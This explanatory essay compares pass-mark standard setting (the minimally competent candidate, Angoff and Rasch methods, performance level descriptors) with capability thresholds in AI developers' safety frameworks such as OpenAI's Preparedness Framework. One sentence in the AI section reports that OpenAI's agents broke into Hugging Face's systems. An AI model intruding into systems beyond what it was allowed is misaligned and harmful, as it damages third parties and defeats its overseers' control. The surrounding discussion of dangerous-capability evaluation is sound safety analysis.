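# The minimally competent candidate and performance level descriptors as models for defining a threshold AI

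## Pass marks for people and danger thresholds for AI models

In standard setting, a panel of experts turns a description of acceptable performance into a pass mark. Testing bodies use it for school examinations, professional certificates and licences to practise. Before choosing a number, the panel usually agrees on a description of the minimally competent candidate, the imagined examinee who only just meets the standard. It often also uses performance level descriptors, which are written statements of what examinees at a given level know and can do. Developers of the most capable AI systems have a related problem. Their safety policies define in words the point at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and somebody then has to decide whether a particular model has reached it.

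### What a pass mark certifies

A licensing board that passes a candidate certifies that the candidate meets a minimum standard. Medical colleges in the United Kingdom, for example, examine doctors during specialist training to check that they have enough knowledge and skill for the next stage of their careers (Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, *Guidance for standard setting*, 2015). School tests often sort people into more than two groups. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of what American pupils know, has basic, proficient and advanced levels, so it needs a boundary between each level and the next.

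*Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs* (Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues, 2018) describes how a certifying organisation develops an examination and arrives at a score. The organisation first states whom it means to certify. It then studies the job to find out what people in that role do and what knowledge, skills and abilities the work demands. Question writers cover these in suitable proportions, and the finished examination places each candidate on a continuum from low to high mastery. The organisation needs a cut score, the test score that separates one level from the next, only after these steps.

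Competence varies gradually, but a single mark either side of a cut score can decide whether a nurse gets a licence. Fabrey and colleagues note that sorting everybody into two groups discards much of the information in the scores about differences between people. Because scores also contain measurement error, some candidates who deserve to pass will fail, and some who deserve to fail will pass. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges wants examining boards to weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake and settle a policy on them. A board that worries mostly about unsafe doctors has a reason to set the cut score higher than one that worries mostly about wasted training.

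This kind of standard setting is criterion-referenced, meaning that candidates pass by reaching a fixed standard, regardless of how others do.

### Why a panel needs a description before a number

*An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996), a teaching text for people who build tests, uses the measurement specialist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard and a passing score. A performance standard is the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose. A passing score is the point on the score scale that puts this idea into practice. The panel's job is to translate the standard into a score.

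Most panellists are subject-matter experts who already hold the credential, though people who supervise newly certified staff may also sit. All of them should know both the examination's content and the people who take it. Fabrey and colleagues advise including a few recently certified members, whose expectations of a newcomer are often more realistic than those of long-established members. They are wary of some conflicts of interest, such as those of instructors whose reputations depend on pass rates and of established practitioners, who may be inclined to set the bar too high. A psychometrician, a specialist in the theory of testing, trains the panel and keeps any one member from dominating. The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges reports recommended panel sizes ranging from 5 to 30 judges, with a consensus around 10 to 15. A larger panel usually gives a more stable average, but Cizek cautions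 that the usual formula for that stability assumes a random sample of independent judges, and organisers seldom choose panels that way.

The most common procedure for professional credentials, the Angoff method, shows why the panel cannot start with the number. In the original version of 1971, each panellist reads each question and estimates the probability that a "minimally acceptable person" would answer it correctly. The organisers average the estimates across panellists and add them up across questions. If J panellists judge N questions, and p_ij is panellist j's estimate for question i, the recommended cut score is

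c = (1/J) Σ_j Σ_i p_ij

On a test of three questions with average estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the borderline candidate's expected score is 1.8 out of 3, or 60%. Because this candidate is imaginary, two panellists who both understand a question may still give it different estimates, such as 0.8 and 0.5, if one imagines a stronger newcomer than the other does. Panels therefore describe the candidate first and typically practise on a few questions before the real ratings begin.

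Other methods also depend on how panellists picture the borderline candidate. In the Bookmark method, the organisers arrange the questions from easiest to hardest, and each panellist marks the place where the borderline candidate would stop answering correctly. Some organisers define "would" as at least a 50% chance of a correct answer and others as at least 67%, so the same candidate can meet the looser definition on a question but not the stricter one.

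The borderline group method uses real people. Experts pick out candidates whom they judge barely qualified on evidence other than the examination, and the group's typical score becomes the recommended pass mark. Fabrey and colleagues report that credentialing bodies rarely do this, because they seldom have such independent evidence or can't afford to collect it for enough candidates. The experts would still need some idea of "barely qualified" to choose the group. Cizek makes the more general claim that all standard setting refers to a hypothetical person or to an abstraction such as "borderline proficiency".

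Specialists have disagreed about what a cut score represents. Early work often assumed that a correct cut score existed and that the panel was estimating it, much as a pollster estimates a population average from a sample. In 1978 Gene Glass criticised standard setting as a whole, calling the decisions behind standards "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined". Many of his colleagues came to agree that no correct cut score exists, but they did not conclude that standard setting was worthless. Cizek compares it to due process in law, where a result is defended by showing that rational rules were properly followed. Fabrey and colleagues repeat a saying among psychometricians that standard setting is "arbitrary but not capricious", meaning that the panel can give reasons for its judgements but nobody can prove them correct.

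This is also why the panel only recommends a pass mark, which a certification board or other responsible authority may approve, adjust or reject. Fabrey and colleagues call the final choice "a policy decision, not a calculation", since there is usually no outside criterion that would show one standard to be more correct than another.

### What triggers a safeguard on an AI model

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares several ways of setting thresholds in its briefing *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025).

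A developer could base the threshold on the amount of computation used in training. This is easy to measure but an imperfect guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation. The Forum would use it at best as a first filter. Alternatively, a developer could set a limit on the risk itself, stated as a probability and a size of harm. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI developers lack the long accident records and well-understood failure modes that those regulators have.

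Most frameworks therefore rely on a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. It regards capability thresholds as a compromise, more closely tied to harm than computation limits and easier to measure than risk. It concedes that they may not account for how people use a system after release, and it lists how to determine that a model has crossed one as an open question.

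OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. It is concerned with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development. In the 2025 text, OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would suffice at Critical, and it committed to halting further development until it had.

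On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra its first model at that level because, with suitable tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Between the two announcements, the company disclosed that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July.) The definitions matter to regulators too. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document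 explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, and it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Evaluation, elicitation and uplift

Developers use evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to look for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers. Before testing, it sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, meaning a level of performance that suggests the model may have reached High or Critical. It can add slower work such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or assessments by outside organisations.

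An indicative threshold is much like a cut score, but reaching it does not settle whether a model has crossed the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which weighs all the evidence together, including how sound the tests were. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold or that it has not, or it can ask for more research. It then recommends safeguards, which senior management approves or rejects. A committee of the board oversees management's decisions.

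A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out the most it can do. A human candidate in a licensing examination normally wants to pass and shows what she knows. A model that refuses questions about pathogens, however, may score close to zero even though anyone who gets round the refusals can still draw on its knowledge. OpenAI therefore tests a version that rarely refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available scaffolds, the surrounding software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It still treats the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better techniques. Although a high score on a sound test shows that the model has the capability, a low score may show only that the testers did not find it.

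Uplift, the third idea, is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with a stated baseline of other tools. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons depends on uplift, specifically whether the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Because uplift compares people's performance, a model might answer every question in a virology examination and still provide little uplift if the novices could have found the same answers in a textbook or if their real difficulty was handling the equipment. The result also depends on the baseline. Uplift measured against the tools of 2021 includes help that an older chatbot already gives.

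### The two lines compared

A pass mark and a capability threshold both divide a continuous scale in two. A trainee's grasp of anaesthesia grows by degrees, and so does a model's skill at finding flaws in software. Both lines are first described in words, such as "competent to practise" or "meaningful assistance", and the side on which a candidate or model falls has significant consequences. A mistake can let through an unsafe practitioner or a model without safeguards, or it can hold back a practitioner or model that posed no problem, and either mistake does some harm.

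The main difference is in the steps between the written definition and the final judgement. A testing panel first describes a candidate who is exactly at the pass mark, then judges the examination against that description. In the procedure described above, OpenAI goes directly from the definition to a set of evaluations, and then to its advisory group's judgement.

Better measurement alone would not fill the gap. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes capability thresholds that all developers would share. The company thinks the most promising basis is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, and it accepts that interpreting the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". Like an exam mark, a perplexity figure is a point on a scale. Somebody still has to describe what a model at that point can do and justify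 setting the threshold there rather than slightly higher or lower.

Testing practice suggests describing a "threshold model", the weakest model that meets a capability threshold, as the counterpart of the minimally competent candidate. A written description of that model might make a framework's definition clearer, easier to check and harder to bend. The definition would be clearer if two people who now read "meaningful assistance" differently came to picture the same model. Outsiders could check a decision more easily if they could compare the evaluation results with the description. Bending is a worry because a company usually decides whether its own product is dangerous when the product is nearly ready to sell, and so has money at stake. To guard against a smaller temptation to manipulate an outcome, the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges says that a panel should decide how it will treat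 outlying judges before the judging starts.

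## The minimally competent candidate

### From the F-D student to the newly licensed practitioner

In 1954 Leo Nedelsky proposed a way to set the pass mark on a multiple-choice test without comparing students with one another. He wanted an "absolute" standard, one that depended only on the instructor's judgement of what counts as adequate achievement. To find it, he imagined an "F-D student" on the border between F, the failing grade in American schools, and D, the lowest passing grade. Cizek quotes his definition of this student. For each question, the instructor picks out the wrong answers that the lowest D student should be able to reject. The F-D student knows just enough to reject those answers and guesses at random among the rest.

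In *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, Zieky and Perie reproduce an example from a language test. The correct answer, "better than", completes a sentence comparing the singer Marian Anderson with other contraltos. A judge might decide that a borderline student would reject "more well than" and "more better over" but might still choose "the best of". That leaves two answers, so the student has a 1 in 2 chance of answering correctly. The pass mark is the sum of these chances over all the questions.

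The F-D student is a crude model of a person because she never leans towards one of the remaining answers. Her chance of getting a question right can be 1/2 or 1 but nothing in between, and judges seldom claim that she is certain to be right. Lorrie Shepard, a measurement specialist, suspected that this is one reason why Nedelsky's method often gives lower pass marks than others. Bandaranayake (2008), in *Setting and maintaining standards in multiple choice examinations*, cites a comparison on a single examination in which Nedelsky's method gave a pass mark of 49% and Robert Ebel's gave 68%. Ebel's method also starts from a minimally competent candidate, but judges group the questions by difficulty and relevance and estimate her success in each group.

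The phrase "minimally acceptable person" comes from William Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation. He used it in 1971 in a long chapter on test scales, which ETS reprinted as the book *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984). Chapman (2014), in *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education*, reproduces his nine-sentence description of the method. Judges decide, for each question, whether a minimally acceptable person could answer it correctly. Each yes counts as one mark, and the total is the pass mark. Angoff added that judges could do the same for a "lowest honors person" to find the honours mark, so the method can set the minimum score for any category.

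The probability estimates that most panels now use appear only in a footnote, where Angoff suggested that judges think of many minimally acceptable people and estimate what proportion would succeed. In the early 1980s Michael Zieky, who also worked on standard setting at ETS, asked him whether judges should consider what the person "could" or "would" answer. Angoff replied that he didn't think it mattered very much. Other researchers have since observed that people usually take "should" as a higher target than "would".

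Angoff did not cite Nedelsky, and other writers of the 1970s coined their own labels, such as Ebel's "minimally qualified (barely passing) applicant". Zieky thought all these labels described the same candidate. Over time "borderline" became the usual word, which Chapman thinks did real damage.

According to Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, a licence is meant to ensure that practitioners have at least the minimum competence needed to protect the public. By one estimate from 2015, more than 1,100 occupations in the United States required a licence. Certification often marks a more advanced level, so the minimally competent candidate for a specialist certificate in surgery is a far stronger doctor than the one for a general medical licence.

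The purpose of licensing also limits what a panel can reasonably put in its description of the minimally competent candidate. Critics have long complained that professions use licensing to keep out capable people, and a description that asks for more than safe practice requires supports that complaint. When a licensing board in Utah ordered a woman to stop braiding hair without a licence, a court ruled for her because the service fell outside the board's interest in protecting the public.

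Fabrey and colleagues recommend several exercises for writing a profile of the minimally competent candidate. The panel can start from the eligibility rules, since a candidate who must have a degree and three years' experience will have at least the skills these bring. It can write separate profiles of an unqualified, a minimally qualified and a highly qualified candidate, and look for what distinguishes them. It can also list the tasks a newly certified person should perform without supervision, and those employers would not yet entrust to her. The Medical Council of Canada sent its panellists descriptions of a poor, a borderline and a good candidate before the panel met.

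### Three different people on the border

A panellist can take "only just meets the standard" to describe any of three people. One is the weakest candidate who should pass. Zieky and Perie define the borderline this way, as the point where the worst performer who deserves to pass becomes indistinguishable from the best performer who deserves to fail.

A panellist may instead picture the candidate about whom judges can't make up their minds. In a passage that Chapman quotes, John Norcini, a specialist in medical assessment, described the borderline group as people with "a 50% chance of passing". If judges could sort everybody with confidence, the candidate they can't decide on would also be the weakest who should pass. But there is usually a band of candidates whom judges would neither confidently pass nor confidently fail. The candidate they can't decide on is in the middle of that band,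 and the weakest candidate they are sure should pass is at the top.

The choice between them depends partly on whether a board gives candidates the benefit of the doubt. Stone, in *A Standard of Importance*, cites a remark by fellow measurement specialists Wright and Grosse that "failing the possibly incompetent" demands a higher standard than "passing the probably competent". A board that refuses a licence to anyone it doubts will set its standard at the top of the band, while one that passes people who are more likely competent than not will set it in the middle.

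The minimally competent candidate is easily confused with the typical member of the lowest passing group, such as the average newly qualified nurse. Zieky and Perie warn against using this typical member, because the average person in a category is a poor guide to where the category begins. Panellists meet ordinary newcomers every year but have little reason to remember the one who barely passed. The British medical colleges ask standard setters to think of a reference group such as the "day one specialist", and panellists could well picture a typical new specialist. If the panel then sets the pass mark at that specialist's expected score, roughly half of the newcomers it meant to accept will fall below it.

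The glossary in the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' guidance defines borderline candidates statistically, as real examinees whose results fall close to the pass mark and whom the examination may therefore have misclassified. Nobody can identify these candidates until a pass mark exists, so a panel can't use them to choose one.

### How a description becomes a cut score

The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives a precise way to see how much these readings matter. It places a candidate's ability, θ, and a question's difficulty, β, on the same scale. The probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

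P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

When a candidate's ability equals a question's difficulty, she has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If her ability is one unit higher, the odds of a correct answer are about 2.7 times as high, and her chance is 73%.

In this model a description of the minimally competent candidate picks out one ability, θc. The cut score is her expected score, which is the sum of her probabilities over all the questions:

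c = Σ_i 1 / (1 + exp(−(θc − β_i)))

This is the same sum that an Angoff panel computes, with the model's probabilities in place of the panellists' estimates.

Take an examination of 100 questions, with 20 at each of the difficulties −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose that judges would confidently fail anyone with an ability below 0 and confidently pass anyone above 0.8. The undecided candidate, in the middle of that band, has an ability of 0.4. The weakest candidate whom the judges are sure should pass has an ability of 0.8. Suppose also that the typical newcomer in the passing group has an ability of 1.4. The model gives each of them these chances of a correct answer:

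| Difficulty of question | Undecided candidate (θ = 0.4) | Weakest clear pass (θ = 0.8) | Typical newcomer (θ = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Expected score out of 100 | 58.8 | 67.2 | 78.0 |

For the same questions and candidates, reading the description as an ability of 0.4 gives a cut score of about 58.8, and reading it as 0.8 gives about 67.2. A candidate whose ability is exactly 0.4 would pass about half the time if the board required 59 marks, but only about 3% of the time if it required 68. If the candidates' abilities followed a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 15% would lie between the two readings. Mistaking the typical newcomer for the borderline one would raise the cut score by another 11 points.

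The same arithmetic can be used to compare Angoff's main procedure with what he called a "slight variation" in a footnote. Under the main procedure, a judge decides yes or no on whether the candidate would answer each question correctly. If yes means "more likely than not", a candidate with an ability of 0.8 gets a yes on 80 questions, so the pass mark is 80. The variation adds up her probabilities of answering correctly, which gives 67.2. For a candidate with an ability of 0.4, the two procedures nearly agree, at 60 and 58.8. Whether the variation is slight therefore depends on where the candidate's ability falls among the difficulties of the questions.

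Thinking in terms of θc lets the description of the minimally competent candidate stay fixed when the examination changes. If next year's questions were all half a unit harder, the candidate with an ability of 0.4 would expect about 47.8 marks instead of 58.8, and the pass mark should fall by the same amount. For this reason, Bandaranayake criticises the common practice of keeping the same percentage pass mark every year.

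The model is limited because it treats competence as a single quantity and assumes that every question separates strong from weak candidates equally well. It converts a panel's reading of the description into a number of marks, but it can't determine which θc is right.

### What a person adds to a list of skills

Most profiles list the skills a newcomer needs, and a panel could use that list alone. Imagining a person adds information about how the skills combine, what their limits are and what kinds of mistakes the person still makes.

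Zieky and Perie give an example that shows why the combination of a candidate's skills matters. A test has a cut score of 30 in algebra and 26 in geometry, and a student scores 36 and 20, so her total of 56 equals the sum of the two cut scores. She passes if strength in one subject can make up for weakness in the other, and fails if she must pass each separately. A panel can't tell which rule applies from a list that names algebra and geometry, but it has to decide when it asks whether this student is acceptable. Zieky and Perie think that compensation makes sense in many school subjects but not in a test of English for learners, because good reading doesn't make up for being unable to speak. To exclude a candidate who reads well but can't speak, a panel needs separate cut scores rather than a single total.

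Lists also tend to include only what a candidate can do. A profile built with the exercises Fabrey and colleagues describe also includes work she should not yet do alone, and may name tasks she would find uniformly hard. Experts could easily defend every item on a long list of essentials, so these limits help a panel notice when it has described an experienced colleague instead.

Nedelsky started with errors. A list of skills might include using comparative forms correctly, but his judges had to decide which incorrect forms a student would reject and which would still tempt her. Their decisions describe what she knows more specifically. They are also easier to check, because test results show how often students near the pass mark chose each wrong answer.

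### Whether the candidate is a fiction

Specialists in standard setting mostly accept that the minimally competent candidate is imaginary. Shepard described the standard as "a psychological construct in the judges' minds". The dispute is about whether such a construct can support decisions about real people.

Chapman, who taught at a small Australian medical school, calls the definition of the borderline group that medical schools usually use "quite illusory". In his view, "minimally acceptable" could refer to definite knowledge and skills, but "borderline" only names the people about whom examiners are unsure. He argues that examiners have to draw on students they have taught to picture this group, so the supposedly absolute standard becomes a comparison with past students.

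He also tested whether examiners could predict how borderline students would perform. Before examinations in 2010, 2011 and 2012, a panel at his school agreed on an estimate of the proportion of borderline students who would answer each question correctly. Chapman compared these estimates with the results of students whose total scores fell near the pass mark. Among questions with the same estimate, the actual success rate often ranged from 0 to 1. He cites an earlier study by James Impara and Barbara Plake in which 26 schoolteachers made similar predictions about their own pupils on a familiar science test. Only 23% of their estimates for borderline pupils came within 0.10 of the true figure.

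Some of the scatter in Chapman's data comes from the small number of borderline students, 11 in 2010, 3 in 2011 and 9 in 2012. With three students, the success rate on a question can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and even with eleven, chance typically moves it by about 0.15. Chapman answers that his conclusion rests on 75 to 95 questions in each examination, but more questions don't make the rate on any one of them more precise. His comparison with the 21 lowest scorers of 2010 is stronger evidence, because the success rates there were also widely scattered, and by more than chance would explain in a group of that size.

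Bad predictions for single questions do not necessarily produce a bad pass mark. Chapman concedes that the errors in his data looked random, so they may not have biased the total. If a panel's estimates on 100 questions were each off by about 0.2 in random directions, the total would typically be off by only 2 marks. The difference between the readings of 0.4 and 0.8 was more than 8 marks, because a stronger imagined candidate raises every estimate. On these figures, picturing the wrong candidate distorts the pass mark more than misjudging individual questions. However, estimates can also be biased when panellists agree about the candidate, and the teachers in Impara and Plake's study systematically underestimated their borderline pupils.

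Defenders of the method therefore ask for a check against real results. Zieky and Perie reprint advice from an older ETS manual that judgements about a hypothetical person need a "reality check". If the results don't fit a borderline test taker, the organisers should be ready to admit that the method may have failed and to choose the cut score in some other way. The borderline group method, which uses real candidates, offers a further test. Bandaranayake says that the method applies only if the candidates' scores cluster together. Widely spread scores would suggest that the judges had no single kind of candidate in mind, or that the examination measures something other than what the judges had noticed in them.

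Zieky and Perie also reject the idea that knowledge of past candidates contaminates a standard. They argue that all cut scores ultimately depend on norms, because nobody would require pupils to run a mile in three minutes to count as proficient in physical education. They thus accept Chapman's claim that judges rely on experience of real students, but deny that this is a defect. However, if the usual quality of candidates declines for some years, judges who base their idea of a candidate on recent cohorts may lower the standard without noticing.

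### Whether the definition is circular

Another objection is that the definition is circular. The candidate is whoever just deserves to pass, and the pass mark is whatever that candidate would score. Norcini's phrase about a 50% chance of passing is open to this objection if "passing" means passing the examination. In the Rasch example, a candidate with an ability of 0.4 has about a 50% chance of passing when the pass mark is 59, and one with an ability of 0.8 has about a 50% chance when it is 67. Any candidate fits the definition if the board sets the pass mark at her expected score, so the definition can't help the board choose between them.

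The definition stops being circular if the panel describes the candidate by something outside the examination. "Can manage a routine anaesthetic without supervision" doesn't mention marks, and supervisors can watch a trainee work and disagree about whether she fits it. A panel may still choose the wrong tasks or misjudge how many questions such a trainee would answer correctly, but evidence could expose either mistake. Bandaranayake, following Kane, suggests specifying the performance standard first and then building an examination to fit it, so that the description can't be written to justify an existing test.

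In medical education, Lane, Roberts and Khanna (2020) note in *Do We Know Who the Person With the Borderline Score is* that disagreement about the concept continues. They propose to clarify it by separating four questions: what the phrase "borderline candidate" implies, who the candidate is, who makes the judgement and under what circumstances. The circumstances matter for any description based on work. A doctor who is just good enough for a post with a consultant nearby may not be good enough for a night shift alone in a small hospital, so a profile that omits the setting can fit two people of different ability.

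Chapman's remedy goes back to Angoff's main procedure and removes the guesswork about people. Judges would ask whether each question covers something that every acceptable candidate must know. Only these questions would count towards the pass mark, each in full, and the minimally acceptable person would be someone who knows all the essentials. This avoids the circularity and makes judges argue about content, which they understand better than a hypothetical student's chances of answering correctly.

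This approach also has drawbacks. On a test with 60 essential questions, the pass mark would be 60. A candidate who knows all the essentials but slips on 5% of them would expect to score 57 on those questions and would need a few marks from the others to pass. Another candidate could miss several essentials and still pass by answering enough of the other questions. Judges would therefore still have to consider how reliably a competent person performs and how far other knowledge can make up for a gap. Chapman does not claim to remove judgement entirely. He accepts that examiners may need to fall back on comparisons between students when the results look anomalous, and he doubts that anyone can reach a truly absolute standard by the usual Angoff method.

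## Four kinds of performance level descriptor and how they are drafted

A licensing board with one pass mark may need only one profile of the minimally competent candidate, but a school test with four levels has three boundaries, and people outside the standard-setting panel also need to know what the levels mean. Question writers need a detailed account before the test exists, and parents want a few sentences after their child has taken it. For years, specialists used "achievement level descriptor" loosely for all of these texts. In 2012 the measurement specialists Karla Egan, Christina Schneider and Steve Ferrara sorted them into four kinds by purpose. *Reporting Achievement Level Descriptors for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (Michaels, Egan and colleagues, 2018) summarises this framework for the board that oversees the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

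### Policy, range, threshold and reporting descriptors

| Kind | Content | Main readers | Time of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | How demanding the level should be, in general terms | Policymakers | First |
| Range | The knowledge and skills found across the whole width of the level | Question writers and teachers | Early, with a revision after the cut score |
| Threshold (or target) | What a pupil exactly at the cut score should know and be able to do | The standard-setting panel | Before the panel judges the questions |
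| Reporting | A summary of what pupils at the level have shown they can do | Parents, journalists and the public | After the authority approves the cut score |

Each kind draws on the ones above it in the table. Suppose a state tests whether pupils can find the main idea of a text. Its policy descriptor for the middle level might call for a satisfactory grasp of grade-level reading, without mentioning main ideas. The range descriptor would cover everything from picking out the topic sentence of a five-sentence paragraph to finding the central idea of a short newspaper article. The threshold descriptor would keep the part that best separates pupils near the cut score. A pupil who has just entered the level might find the topic sentence but usually miss the central idea of the article. The state would use the reporting descriptor to tell parents what pupils at the level had managed to do, which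 might be less than the drafters had hoped.

Range descriptors have to be as detailed as the questions, so if the question writers work on algebra and geometry separately, they need separate statements for each. Threshold descriptors combine these statements, because the panel needs to picture one pupil.

Until there is a cut score, drafters can write only what pupils should be able to do, but afterwards they can use the results to describe what pupils at the level actually do. The policy, range and threshold descriptors in Smarter Balanced's *Initial Achievement Level Descriptors and College Content-Readiness Policy* (2019), written for a group of American states that share tests, are all labelled "initial".

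In this framework, the profile of a minimally competent candidate is a threshold descriptor. OpenAI's phrase "meaningful counterfactual assistance", taken alone, is closer to a policy descriptor. It gives a general idea of how much help is too much but doesn't describe a model that only just provides that much.

### Choosing and naming the levels

In *A Guide to Understanding and Developing Performance Level Descriptors*, Perie (2007) has policymakers decide how demanding each level should be and content experts specify the knowledge and skills it requires. Schneider and Egan's 2014 handbook for the content experts, the Center for Assessment's *Creating Range and Target Performance Level Descriptors*, is intended for large tests that measure pupils' growth as well as their achievement and help authorities judge schools and teachers.

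Policymakers first decide how many levels to use, and Perie advises them to choose as few as the purpose of the test allows. No Child Left Behind, the American school law of 2001, required at least three. Of the 52 jurisdictions that Perie reviewed (the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico), 29 used four. She sees little reason to use more than four, partly because drafters struggle to describe meaningful differences between more levels. Each extra cut score also reduces precision, since a test developer with only one can aim most of the questions at it.

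The Rasch model gives a rough estimate of this loss of precision. If a test has 60 questions whose difficulty exactly matches a single cut score, the standard error of the estimated ability of a pupil at that cut score is about 0.26 units. If the developer instead divides the questions equally among three cut scores spaced 1.5 units apart, the standard error rises to about 0.30 at the middle cut score and 0.34 at the outer two, so more pupils near each boundary will be misclassified.

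Policymakers then name the levels. Perie reports that in 2003 Michael Beck listed kinds of names to avoid, including normative terms such as "average", which compare pupils with one another, and "moving" terms such as "approaching the standard". A moving term fits every pupil in the level, from those who have just entered it to those about to leave, so it makes the borderline pupil harder to picture. Perie and two colleagues recommend neutral labels such as Level 1 and Level 2 because people attach fewer extra meanings to them. Even these need an explanation, because when Perie made her list, Level 1 was the highest level in Michigan and the lowest in Florida.

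Policymakers write a policy descriptor of one or two sentences for each level, which should answer "How good is good enough?" The same words apply to every subject and grade. The 2018 papers of the National Assessment Governing Board's *Committee on Standards, Design and Methodology* reproduce the definitions that the board adopted for NAEP in 1995. Proficient means "solid academic performance" and competency over challenging subject matter. Basic means partial mastery of the knowledge and skills that proficient work requires, and Advanced means performance superior to Proficient. The definitions of Basic and Advanced both refer to Proficient, so any vagueness in that word affects all three levels. NAEP has no descriptor for pupils below Basic, although many states describe what pupils in their lowest level can do.

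Small differences in these sentences may matter a great deal. In 2003 Beck found that states described their Proficient level in 15 different ways, including "satisfactory achievement" and "mastery of grade-level standards". Perie expects a panel working from "satisfactory" to set a lower cut score than one working from "mastery". This is plausible, but she infers it from the wording and doesn't compare panels that used each version.

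Policymakers may write the policy descriptors by themselves, with a few content experts, or during the first hour or two of the drafting workshop. Perie wants the responsible authority to approve them formally before anyone adds content.

### Adding the content

A committee of five to eight people can write the full descriptors. Content experts contribute their knowledge of the subject and of how pupils learn it, and policymakers judge whether the result is politically acceptable. The committee first reads the test's blueprint, which sets out the topics the questions cover and in what proportions, and then agrees on what the policy descriptors mean.

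Perie adapts a sequence that Craig Mills and Richard Jaeger published in 1998. They had the committee work directly from a set of test questions, but she prefers to start from the blueprint and use questions only as examples, because developers replace questions from year to year. A mathematics test might include a question about money one year and a question about time the next. If the committee wrote "can work out the change from a purchase" because of the first question, the descriptor would be out of date a year later.

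The committee usually starts with the middle level. *Writing Performance Level Descriptors* (Perie, Hess and Gong, 2008) recommends writing Proficient first, then Basic, then Advanced. Members list in rough notes what a proficient pupil should know in each part of the subject. They then ask what distinguishes pupils at each of the other levels from proficient ones. A stronger pupil may know more content, reason about it in a more demanding way, or apply it in unfamiliar settings.

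A pupil can make one of these kinds of progress without another. In reading, one pupil might analyse an author's methods in an easy story, while another can only summarise, but can summarise a difficult text. The committee has to decide whether deeper reasoning or a harder text counts for more. Otherwise, the descriptors will not make clear which level either pupil belongs in.

A descriptor should also show how much of the test each topic makes up. Perie and colleagues examined a state where algebra accounted for 10% of the mathematics marks in grade 3 and 50% in grade 8. The grade 8 descriptor contained only one clear reference to algebra, a short sentence about solving multi-step equations. A teacher who planned lessons from that descriptor could not have told that algebra made up half the test.

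Programmes organise the drafting in different ways. For NAEP's technology and engineering test, three groups each drafted one level, and members moved between groups so that everybody worked on every level. Many states give all the levels for a grade to one group, which makes it easier to keep them consistent. According to *ILEARN Range Performance Level Descriptors*, which Flores (2018) presented to Indiana's board of education, the state first approved the policy descriptors and then enlisted educators to write range descriptors, which it planned to publish for question writers to use.

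### Separating one level from the next

Drafters can separate two levels by listing different skills or by requiring the same skills to a greater degree. Perie gives an example of each. In New Jersey's descriptors for grade 4 reading, advanced pupils did everything that proficient pupils did and also combined details from a text to produce new ideas. In Puerto Rico's descriptors for grade 4 English, proficient pupils "usually" identified cause and effect in a passage and advanced pupils did so "consistently".

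In 2007 Perie thought that neither approach was always right and that content experts should choose between them. A year later, Perie and colleagues pointed out a weakness in distinguishing levels by degree alone. Their example descriptor listed the same 11 mathematical activities at all four levels, from recognising patterns to basic algebra. Only the success rate changed, from "limited success" at the bottom to performing the activities "consistently" at the top. This implies that pupils improve at every activity at the same pace, which may be false, since a pupil might master place value long before she can work out a probability.

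Four rules for individual sentences follow from this advice and from reviewers' checklists. Of the better sentences below, the first and last are invented, and the other two adapt wording from descriptors that Perie and her colleagues collected.

| Rule | Weak sentence | Better sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Use a verb that an observer can check | Has a conceptual understanding of fractions and decimals | Puts 1/2, 0.6 and 3/4 in order on a number line |
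| State what is new at this level | Solves problems with whole numbers (at both Basic and Proficient) | Multiplies to solve problems that Basic pupils solve by repeated addition |
| Do not rely on a bare "some" or "consistently" | Consistently identifies the main idea | Identifies the main idea of a passage that does not state it |
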